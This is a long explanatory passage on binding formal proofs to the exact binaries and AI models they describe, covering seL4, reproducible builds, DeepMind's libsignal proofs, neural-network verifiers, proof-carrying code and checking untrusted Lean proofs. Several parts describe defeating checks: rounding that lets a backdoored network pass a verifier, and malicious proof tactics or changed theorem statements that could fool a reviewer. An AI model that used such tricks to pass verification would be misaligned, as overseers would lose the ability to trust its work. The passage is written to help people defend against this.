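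The seL4 kernel is open source, so anyone may alter it and sell the result. The seL4 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2020, can limit misleading claims about the kernel in two ways. It publishes the list of configurations that have proofs, so customers can compare a supplier's settings with the list. It also has grounds to object when a company sells an altered kernel as though it were the proved one, because the name seL4 is a registered trademark. However, a company that renames its altered kernel can still call it "verified", because the foundation does not own that word. Customers then have to find out for themselves what the company proved.

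A device company that wants to rely on seL4's proofs should therefore ask for the kernel version, the complete build settings, the board and the compiler version, which the statement "We use seL4" does not provide.

### Arriving at the same hash

Once somebody has validated a binary, other people need to know whether they have the same one. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the date or the name of the engineer's folder into the file, or a build tool may process source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers remove these differences by fixing the recorded date, sorting the files and specifying the version of every tool.

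Two organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the file came from that source code and nobody added anything on one of the build machines. The device company cannot do this itself because the supplier keeps its source secret. An auditor with access to the source could rebuild the library and tell the company the hash.

A matching hash does not show that the compiler worked correctly, since two people who use the same faulty compiler will get the same faulty file. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed how a malicious compiler could insert a back door into a login program, and into any new version of the compiler, without leaving a trace in the source code of either. Reproducible builds therefore work best together with translation validation. Once validation has shown that one binary is correct, a matching rebuild shows that another party's copy is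 the same binary.

### Proving the binary itself

The most direct approach is to make the machine code the subject of the theorem from the start. The prover needs a formal semantics of the processor: a mathematical description of its registers and memory, and of how each instruction changes them. A compiler for 64-bit ARM might turn the earlier function `fits` into four instructions:

```
add   w0, w0, #4      (add 4 to n)
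cmp   w0, #64         (compare the total with 64)
cset  w0, ls          (result is 1 if the total is at most 64, otherwise 0)
ret                   (return the result)
```

In the semantics, `w0` is a 32-bit register, so the addition wraps round when the total reaches 4,294,967,296. An attempt to prove that n is at most 60 whenever the result is 1 now fails, because the claim is false for exactly four values of n, from 4,294,967,292 to 4,294,967,295. A proof about the binary has to account for the numbers the processor actually uses, and it removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

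Binary proofs are harder to write because a few lines of source code can become hundreds of instructions, with no variable names or data types to guide the proof. For a long time this made them impractical for large programs. AI agents have changed that. The joint project of Anthropic and Theorem used binary proofs for its RISC-V test programs, and Google DeepMind used them in November 2026 for a much more ambitious property.

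### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Signal's own implementation is a library called libsignal. Chaudhuri and colleagues set out to prove that the compiled library provides the protocol's security guarantees, using their system AlphaProof Code.

Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on version 0.105.4 of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs concern a small command-line program, often called a harness, linked with libsignal. The harness calls the library's functions for starting a one-to-one conversation and exchanging messages. The team compiled it with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit version of ARM, and did not alter libsignal's code to make the proofs easier. They describe the results as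 the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

**Specifications.** Researchers and several AI models first wrote Signal's security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed each specification. The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the exchange at the start of a conversation in which the two parties agree on a secret key. The Triple Ratchet then gives every message a new key. The news site anoni.net (2026), in *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats*, explains the main properties:

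- Forward secrecy means that earlier messages stay unreadable even if an attacker later obtains a key.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation recovers after a theft of the current keys, provided that the attacker does not actively interfere with the next key update.
- Authentication means that each party is really exchanging keys with the other and not with an impostor.

The attacker in these specifications controls the network and Signal's servers, and can also steal long-term keys or everything one party's program has stored.

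The specifications and definitions that a reader must trust total about 18,000 lines, and the description of AArch64 machine code adds about 8,000. An error in those 8,000 lines could mean that the theorems don't hold for a real ARM processor.

Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof, though Kohli and Chaudhuri give the total as "over three million" in the company's announcement. Five people completed the work in four weeks without writing any proofs by hand, and the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. In the gatekeeping step, Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by quietly changing a theorem. This step does not help if the approved specification is itself wrong, so the team also had to test the specifications.

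For this test, the researchers took two vulnerabilities that Signal had fixed long before and put them back into isolated copies of the code. The agents produced machine-checked proofs that each faulty binary violated a security theorem, so the specifications were precise enough to rule out two mistakes that real programmers had made. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a WIRED report that the system showed the buggy protocol "could not be formally verified". That is a weaker claim, because a failure to find a proof might only mean that the agents were not good enough. Both binaries violated theorems in what cryptographers call the symbolic model, so the test gives less reason for confidence in the theorems that use a different model.

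**Cryptographic assumptions.** A symbolic model assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing about the message. Analysts can use it to find errors in the order and contents of messages, but not to judge how hard the actual encryption is to break. The team used this model to prove that the initial handshake stays secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer. The other theorems use a computational model, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker may run any practical algorithm on a conventional computer. They show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its underlying cryptographic functions.

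The proofs assume that those functions are strong and that libsignal's code computes them correctly. The team wrote specifications for the functions but did not prove that the code meets them. The proofs also leave out key generation, which is a significant omission given what happened at Debian, where the encryption was sound but the keys were easy to guess. They do not cover side channels either, such as an attacker working out a key from how long a calculation takes. For SPQR, the part of the Triple Ratchet meant to restore security against quantum computers after a theft, the proofs establish only that adding it leaves the protocol no weaker than the older Double Ratchet.

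Within these limits, the project is strong evidence about libsignal. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered, and its files are public.

### What a phone would still need

Phones do not run the DeepMind harness. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that the team did not verify the Android and iPhone apps, and expects the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even if the source code is unchanged, the machine code can differ. Android phones and iPhones mostly use AArch64 processors, but neither runs the Linux build in the theorem. The compiler produces different files for each, and the apps call libsignal from code in other programming languages.

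For the theorems to cover someone's phone, four further things would have to be true:

1. The app contains libsignal 0.105.4, or somebody has repeated the proofs for the version it does contain. Google told WIRED that the method takes a great deal of computation, so new proofs for every release could be expensive.
2. Somebody has proved the phone's own binary, or has shown by translation validation that its protocol functions behave like those in the harness.
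3. The app uses the library as the theorems assume. Each party has only one device, whereas many people link a laptop to their Signal account. The parties also hold each other's correct identity keys from the beginning. In practice, two users can check this by comparing the safety numbers that the app displays, but many never do.
4. The file on the phone is the one that somebody proved. Signal publishes instructions for reproducing its Android app from source, so a technically skilled user can compare the two. This is harder on an iPhone, because Apple encrypts the apps it distributes.

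Even on a phone that met all four conditions, the proofs would cover only one-to-one chats, not group chats or the feature that hides the sender's identity from the server. Malicious software on the phone could still read messages off the screen. WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but DeepMind did not examine WhatsApp's software.

None of this means that Signal's users are in danger. The apps and the harness share most of their source code, and a mistake in the shared protocol logic would probably have shown up in the proofs. This is a reasonable argument for greater confidence in the apps, but it is an engineering judgement that a recipient should not cite as a theorem.

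### The same bytes on another machine

Leip announced the x86 proof for the security firm Zellic on October 30, 2026, eleven days before DeepMind's announcement. It proves a much simpler property, that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, and involves no cryptography. The proof covers a run from when Linux starts the program to when the program exits, which includes code that most programmers never see. Before a simple C program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the smaller library musl does on RISC-V.

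Some of that start-up code inspects the processor and chooses among the several versions of common functions in the library glibc. On Leip's development machine, it chose a version of `strcmp` that uses AVX-512, a recent set of instructions. On an older x86 processor, the same file with the same hash would run a different version, so the theorem has to assume a specific processor.

Linux also places a small library, called the vDSO, in the memory of each program it starts. The library's code comes from the kernel, so a change to it would not affect the hash of the program's file. The theorem assumes that the vDSO is either identical to the one on the team's test system or absent.

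Leip's team had fewer of these problems because it chose a single-threaded program that is statically linked, so glibc is part of the file, and loaded it at a fixed address. Many ordinary programs have none of these features. The team began in mid-September 2026 and calls the result a research preview. Its property is less impressive than DeepMind's, but its list of assumptions is a better guide for binding a proof to a real machine. The list shows that the record should include the processor, kernel version and settings as well as the hash.

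### Binding the proof to the monitor

The strictest way to tie a proof to a program is to have the machine check the proof whenever it loads the program. *Keel* does this for BPF programs, small pieces of code that users load into the Linux kernel. Normally the kernel analyses such a program and rejects it if it cannot tell that the program is safe. With Keel, the program can supply a proof that it is safe. Nobody has to compare versions or hashes, because the program that passes the check is the one that runs. The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. An earlier project with the same aim, ExoBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large, and it would be impractical for a bedside monitor to check millions of lines each time it starts.

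The device company can instead check the proof once and use hashes to follow the file from there. It needs the same hash in three places:

| Place | Who computes the hash | Likely meaning of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Device company or its auditor, from the bytes in the proof files | The claim sheet names a different file from the one the supplier proved |
| Release | Device company, from the library it received | The supplier shipped another version or build |
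| Device | Each monitor, from the installed library when it starts | Someone has updated, replaced or damaged the library |

The supplier's proof files should contain the library's bytes as data, and the theorem should refer to that data. A hash in a comment or on the claim sheet is not enough. The company's engineers can then extract the bytes, compute their hash and compare it with the claim sheet. If the supplier won't release the proof files, an auditor has to make the comparison for the engineers.

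If the device company links the library statically into its own program, the linker fills in memory addresses throughout the library's code. The bytes in the monitor then no longer match the bytes in the theorem, even though nobody has made a mistake. The company could keep the library as a separate file and ask the supplier to prove it for every address at which the monitor might load it. Or the supplier could prove the finished program after linking, but the device company would then have to share its binary and wait for a new proof whenever it changed its own code.

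The weak point on the device is the software that reports the hash. An attacker who has replaced the library may also have altered this software to report the expected hash. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs the report, makes this much harder. A hash that the monitor computes at start-up also can't reveal later changes in memory.

The monitor should report its processor model, operating-system version and settings along with the hash, since the theorem depends on them too. When the supplier issues an urgent security fix, the hash will change and the old theorem will no longer apply. The company should usually install the fix and record that those monitors are running without a proof, rather than leave a known vulnerability in place until a new proof is ready.

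## Tying a claim to a particular AI model

The sepsis-warning AI model in the device company's monitor is a neural network, a large formula built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. A training program adjusted the weights until the network did well on past patients. No engineer wrote a rule for when to warn, so nobody can look up the intended behaviour in the source code.

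Once training ends, however, the network is a fixed function, and engineers can prove things about it.

### Proving that a small change does not matter

The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Suppose the network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. For an input a to which it gives the answer c, the property is:

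```
for every input x:
    if |x_i - a_i| <= e for every i,
    then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other answer j
```

Here f_c(x) is the score of answer c, and e is the largest change allowed in any one number of the input.

A toy version of the sepsis network has two inputs, heart rate x1 and breathing rate x2, both rescaled so that 1 is a worrying value. It has two neurons and a single score:

```
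h1 = max(0, 2*x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
score = h1 - h2 - 1        (warn if the score is above 0)
```

A patient with both readings at 1 scores 2, so the monitor warns. The company wants to prove that the monitor would still warn if each sensor were wrong by up to 0.2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and h2 between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the monitor warns on every input in this range.

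If the sensors can be wrong by 0.5, the same method gives a lowest score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the claim. No input actually scores that low, because h1 is smallest when both readings are 0.5, while h2 is largest when x1 is 1.5 and x2 is 0.5. A verifier can still prove the claim by splitting the region in two. Where x1 is at most x2, h2 is 0 and the score is 2\*x1 + x2 − 1. Where x1 is at least x2, the score is x1 + 2\*x2 − 1. Both are at least 0.5, so the claim holds.

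The best verifiers combine bounds with splitting in this way. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so large networks are hard to verify. The result also covers only readings close to one patient's. It does not show that the patient has sepsis, or how the network treats a patient with quite different readings.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. These are some of the problems the organisers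 set, though the tools did not solve all of them:

| Network | Parameters (weights and constants) | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Advice stays within set limits over whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer when every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in a range, or moves in the expected direction |
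| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

The vision transformers most resemble today's language models, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of small pictures correctly. Their designers made them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* calls complete verification of language models with billions of parameters infeasible at present. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to define a harmful answer in terms of the numbers the model outputs.

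Making a network easier to verify also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as robust to changes of 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. A recipient should therefore ask for both figures, and remember that the certified figure applies to the test pictures, not to those the product will process in use.

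### Certificates for networks

A verifier is a large program and may be wrong. The competition organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a reported proof this way, so they generally accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

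The remedy is the same as for ordinary proofs. The verifier emits a certificate, and a much smaller program checks it. In 2022, Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added certificates to a verifier called Marabou and tried them on the collision-avoidance networks. For the toy network with errors of up to 0.5, the certificate for the case where x1 is at least x2 would contain only the numbers 1 and 2. If the monitor failed to warn, x1 + 2\*x2 would be at most 1. But x1 and x2 are each at least 0.5, and multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives x1 + 2\*x2 ≥ 1.5, a contradiction. The case where x1 is at most x2 needs the numbers 2 and 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region and then does this simple arithmetic for each, using exact fractions if needed.

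The competition does not yet require certificates for proved properties, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal. Until then, a recipient who gets a "verified" result without a certificate can run a second, unrelated verifier on the same network and property.

### When rounding defeats the proof

Even a perfect certificate may be about the wrong arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while processors round. Consider a network that adds a large constant to its input and later subtracts it:

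```
y = (x + 16777216) - 16777216
```

In real arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating point, the usual format for such calculations, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. For every x between 0.5 and 1, the sum therefore rounds back to 16,777,216 and the program returns y as 0, which violates the proved claim.

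In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used this effect to build a network that a leading verifier wrongly accepted as robust, and showed that an attacker could hide a back door in the same way. Jia and Rinard found failures in ordinarily trained networks too, by searching for inputs so close to the limit of what the verifier would accept that rounding error changed the answer.

Some tools have since improved. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Under the competition's tightened rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool avoids a penalty, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still give different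 results on another implementation.

A recipient should ask whether the proof allows for rounding and, if it does not, how much margin it leaves. The toy network's lowest score is 0.5, and with such small weights, any rounding error would be far smaller than that. A proof that did not allow for rounding and had a margin of only 0.0000001 would deserve little trust.

### What identifies an AI system

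Because of rounding, the claim also depends on which processor runs the model. Adding 0.75 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 can give 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.75. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, split long sums among many units, and different types of GPU split them differently. The same weights can therefore produce different scores on two machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists keeping calculations identical to the last bit across hardware as an open problem.

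Other changes have larger effects. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can alter every weight. If it moved the constant in the toy network from 1 to 1.6, a patient with both readings at 0.5 would score −0.1 and the monitor would stay silent. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Each weight may shift slightly, so somebody has to verify the quantised network separately. With ordinary code, an engineer can often see that a patch leaves a function unchanged and reuse its proof. This is rarely possible with a neural network, because most outputs depend on most of the weights.

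Changing another part of the system can change what a claim covers, even if the verified network stays the same. One set of problems in the competition uses small classifiers for sentences, including sentences that ask whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a region of those numbers. If somebody replaces that language model, the theorem remains true, but the region may correspond to different sentences.

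A chatbot's operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message in the AI model's input. A new system prompt changes the input to every conversation, so test results obtained with the old one may no longer hold. Adding tools changes what an output can do. For example, the output "set the dose to 50" can change a patient's dose once somebody connects the AI model to an infusion pump.

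The identity of an AI system therefore has several parts, and a claim sheet should record each of them:

| Part | What to record | Who can change it in a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the exact file, after any fine-tuning or quantisation | Provider |
| Tokenizer (cuts text into the numbered pieces the AI model reads) | Hash | Provider |
| Inference code (runs the network) | Version, hash, number format | Provider |
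| Hardware | Processor model and number of processors | Provider, possibly between two requests |
| Configuration | System prompt, randomness settings, length limits | Customer for its own settings; provider for defaults and hidden instructions |
| Surrounding software | Filters, tools, permissions, data sources | Each party for its own part |

The device company can compute all these hashes for a network inside its own monitor. If it used a hosted language model, the provider could change every part marked "Provider" without notice, unless the contract forbade it. A dated version name helps, but it is a promise about the weights that the customer cannot check. Remote attestation could supply the missing evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that data centres already have suitable hardware, but that providers do not expose it through the interface customers use.

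Frequent changes are also often desirable. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a mathematical proof supporting the continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems for security. A provider that follows this advice will keep producing systems that older proofs and tests do not cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about much more than small changes in input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a proof certificate of its safety, which other parties can check without trusting the developer. Delegation Risk Framework summarises the three components:

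1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example a chance of collision below one in a billion per flight hour.
3. A verifier produces the certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

This is the familiar arrangement of model, specification and proof, except that the model may have to include weather, human bodies or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. They also expect the most likely failure to be a system that stays safe by doing nothing, much like the version of `fits` that rejected every message.

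Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed something related in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which was that safety-critical hardware and software should run only if they came with proofs. Tegmark describes one way to deal with neural networks in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted the learned algorithm as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. A product could then contain the short program instead of the network, which would avoid most of the difficulties with weights and rounding. But Tegmark calls it a toy example, and adding numbers has an exact specification, unlike recognising sepsis.

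### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can obtain the world model or the specification for the dangers that matter most. For example, he thinks that proving a DNA-making machine's products cannot harm people would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is no easier, since a true statement can mislead out of context.

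Dickson also cites the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software. The proofs did not cover the landing itself, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

His last point is that a buyer could not easily confirm that a DNA machine matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits, and that the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which the leading AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

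One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, which was for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list does not require simulating the human body. The correction is fair, but this narrower proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list.

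Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He mainly wants to secure infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, using software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. He expected AI to make such proofs quick and cheap, and by late 2026 it had done so for much software. Another participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that programmers can prove what their own program does. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect.

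Dickson expected AI to give major support for verification only with superintelligence, if at all, but AI began to help sooner than that. The progress has been in proofs about programs, where the specification is comparatively easy to write, and his argument about world models still stands. He overstates his point about chatbots, because a user could check which software is running by remote attestation, without a physical inspection. The user would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

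Experts in formal methods have also considered Omohundro's narrower aim. Sarma, Irving and colleagues surveyed them for a June 2026 report, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the report's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That question concerns ordinary software and hardware, for which writing a specification is feasible. A favourable answer would not support a claim that an AI model gives safe advice.

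### Which claims can have a proof today

The strongest provable claims about frontier AI systems concern the software around the AI model. One example is a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks an AI agent can reach. The sandbox's specification does not refer to the agent's goals or how its neural network works, so a proof that the sandbox meets its specification still holds if the model's weights change.

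| Claim | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI model's program cannot read another program's memory | Proof about the operating system, for a listed configuration |
| Only someone with the release key can replace the weights | Proof about the access-control code, assuming that the signatures are secure |
| A small network gives the same answer after small changes to a given input | Verifier's result, ideally with a certificate |
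| The AI model recognises sepsis | Clinical trial |
| A language model refuses dangerous requests however the user words them | Tests, including deliberate attempts to break it |
| An AI model has no hidden goals | Tests, monitoring and study of its internal workings |

Proofs of the first two kinds are feasible with existing methods, but that does not mean an AI company has them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to build verified software for serving language models. It aims, among other things, to keep customers isolated from one another when their requests share a GPU. The British research agency ARIA is funding Keystone through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* includes secure software, hardware and critical infrastructure among the programme's aims. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes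 a data centre with one-way network links and formally verified protocols to protect the model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying limits on how much data an agent can upload and verifying that the logs of its actions are complete. These are all plans or designs, so a recipient should ask for the finished theorem.

Monitors extend this approach to an agent's individual actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that check an agent's behaviour against rules in formal logic, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. If a hospital required a doctor's approval for every dose change, engineers could prove that the monitor blocks any unapproved change, but they could not prove in the same way that the doctor's decision was right or that the agent had described the patient honestly. Translating ordinary instructions into formal rules is also still difficult.

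The recipient depends on tests for the other claims, and the identity table matters just as much for these. A producer may be able to tie a test result to particular weights with a zero-knowledge proof or by running the test in protected hardware, and an independent auditor can judge whether the test was good. If the device company then fine-tunes its sepsis network on data from a new hospital, the proof about the sandbox still applies, but the clinical trial tested a different AI model.

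## Rechecking the proof on the receiving side

Once the hashes match, the device company knows that the supplier's theorem is about the library in its monitors. It can then check for itself whether the supplier has proved that theorem, because a proof checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof. But the company has to choose the statement to be proved and run a checker it trusts. Proof-carrying code, a scheme from the 1990s, made the recipient responsible for both.

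### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating-system kernel to run code from untrusted users at full speed. Their main experiment used packet filters, short programs that examine each packet of network data and decide whether to pass it to an application. A busy network delivered about 1,000 packets a second, so supervising every step of a filter would have been slow, but an unsupervised filter with a bug could overwrite the kernel's memory.

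The exchange works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte block of scratch memory, and may write only to the scratch memory. It may jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes, and it must leave certain registers alone. The policy also states what the kernel promises in return: register r1 will hold the packet's address and r2 its length, which is at least 64 bytes.
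2. The producer writes the filter in machine code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and proof in one file.
3. The recipient extracts the code and computes from it the condition that has to be true for the code to be safe.
4. The recipient checks that the enclosed proof establishes exactly this condition. If it does, the kernel loads the filter and never has to check it again.

To compute the condition, the kernel works backwards from the last instruction and adds a requirement wherever the code reads or writes memory. For example, a filter that accepts only internet packets has to read the packet's type, which is in bytes 12 and 13. This instruction loads the eight bytes that include them:

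```
LDQ r4, 8(r1)      (load 8 bytes, starting 8 bytes into the packet)
```

The kernel computes this condition, in outline:

```
for every r1 and r2:
    if r2 >= 64
    and r1 + i is readable for every multiple of 8 from 0 up to (not including) r2,
    then r1 + 8 is readable
```

The proof takes i to be 8, which is a multiple of 8 and less than 64, and therefore less than r2. If an attacker changes the 8 in the code to 80, the kernel computes a new condition, that r1 + 80 is readable, and the old proof does not establish it. No other proof could either, because the packet may be only 64 bytes long. An attacker who changes both the code and the proof will succeed only if the new code also obeys the policy. The altered filter might still discard packets the user wanted, since the policy covers only safety.

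Necula and Lee wrote four filters and measured the cost of checking them on a 175 MHz processor:

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Internet and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

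The proofs were about three times as long as the code, and the checker was about five pages of C. The filters ran roughly ten times faster than those of the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted and checked each instruction at run time. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic.

Producing the proofs was the main difficulty. Necula and Lee called their automatic prover a toy, and sometimes had to add facts about arithmetic to it.

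### A smaller trusted part

In this scheme the recipient has to trust the program that computes the condition. If its rule for one instruction is wrong, it may compute too weak a condition, and a valid proof of that condition would let unsafe code in. In Necula's later systems, the recipient also had to trust rules about data types, such as how a list is laid out in memory. Necula proved these rules sound in a separate mathematical argument, which the recipient's computer did not check. These rules also tied the recipient to one programming language and, in effect, one compiler.

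In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (1999) removed both kinds of rule from the trusted part. In their approach, which became known as foundational proof-carrying code, the recipient trusts a standard logic with arithmetic, a definition of what each machine instruction does, and the safety policy. The producer must prove any rules about data types as lemmas and send those proofs too.

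The theorem is directly about numbers in memory. In Appel and Felty's smallest example, the untrusted program consists of the numbers 2210 and 4070, at addresses 100 and 101 of an imaginary machine. The first is an instruction to load a word from the address in register 1, and the second to jump to the address in register 7. The producer has to prove that it is safe to start the machine at address 100. The proof states what must be true before each instruction, for example that register 1 holds a readable address, and shows that each instruction leaves the machine in a state where the next one is safe.

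Such proofs are longer, but Appel and Felty thought a smaller trusted computing base justified the extra length. Their argument is stronger now that AI systems write proofs cheaply. The 2026 proofs about the compiled libsignal harness take the same approach.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

Keel offers complete proofs for BPF programs, which run in Linux and descend from the BSD Packet Filter. Engineers now usually call them eBPF. As the standard kernel's verifier analyses such a program, it keeps a rough description of the possible values in each register, such as a range.

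Because these descriptions are rough, the verifier rejects some safe programs. In one example, a program performs two operations on an unknown number, and the result can only be 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the result is −136, so it never runs. But the verifier's description of the result allows −136, so the verifier examines the branch, finds an error there and rejects the program.

Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (November 2025) proposed that the kernel request a proof at such points. The kernel would send the exact condition to a solver running outside the kernel, then check the returned proof. For the impossible branch, the solver cvc5 returned a proof of 715 steps in 17,244 bytes. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel would only have to rely on a checker of about 5,000 lines, which applies 50 fixed rules. With this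 change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs were about 8 MB and took less than three seconds to check.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, October 2026) describes a Linux kernel that still searches for its own proofs. Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has a prototype closer to the 1996 scheme, in which each program arrives with a certificate and the kernel only checks it, but so far it handles only a subset of eBPF programs. Fink considers the safety policy a central problem. Necula and Lee needed only four rules, whereas a policy for eBPF has to cover every kernel function a program may call, and someone has to update it as the kernel changes.

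### Checking a Lean proof from an untrusted source

The packet filters needed a checker for only one policy, but the recipient of a larger proof normally uses the checker of a general proof language such as Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

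Building a Lean project runs code as well as checking proofs. Authors can write tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof, and a tactic can do anything that the account running the build is allowed to do. A malicious tactic could change the recipient's copy of the expected theorem. The check marks that Lean shows beside a proved theorem are therefore good evidence only if the files were written in good faith.

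For a proof from an untrusted source, the recipient should take these steps:

1. Write the expected statement in a separate file, using only trusted definitions, before building anything from the producer.
2. List the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones. An entry called `sorryAx` in the proof's own list means that the proof is incomplete.
3. Build the producer's files in a sandbox.
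4. Export the finished proof as text, and use only this text from then on.
5. Compare the theorem with the expected statement, including every definition that the statement uses.
6. Replay the proof through Lean's kernel, which checks every step again.
7. Replay it through an independent kernel.

If the supplier will not release the proof, an auditor can take these steps for the device company, or the supplier can offer a zero-knowledge proof that a checker accepted the original proof.

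Several tools automate parts of this procedure:

| Tool | Reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Lean's compiled files | Replays the proof through Lean's kernel |
| SafeVerify | Lean's compiled files | Compares the statement, checks the axioms and replays the proof through Lean's kernel |
| comparator | Source files, which it builds in a sandbox and exports as text | Does the same as SafeVerify, and can also run nanoda |
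| nanoda | Exported text | Checks every step with its own kernel, written in Rust |

According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, created comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The recipient supplies the expected statement and the permitted axioms, and comparator carries out the remaining steps. It compares definitions because a producer could keep a theorem's wording but change what a word means. For example, the phrase "inside the library's block of memory" in the supplier's theorem would exclude nothing if the supplier had redefined the block as the whole memory.

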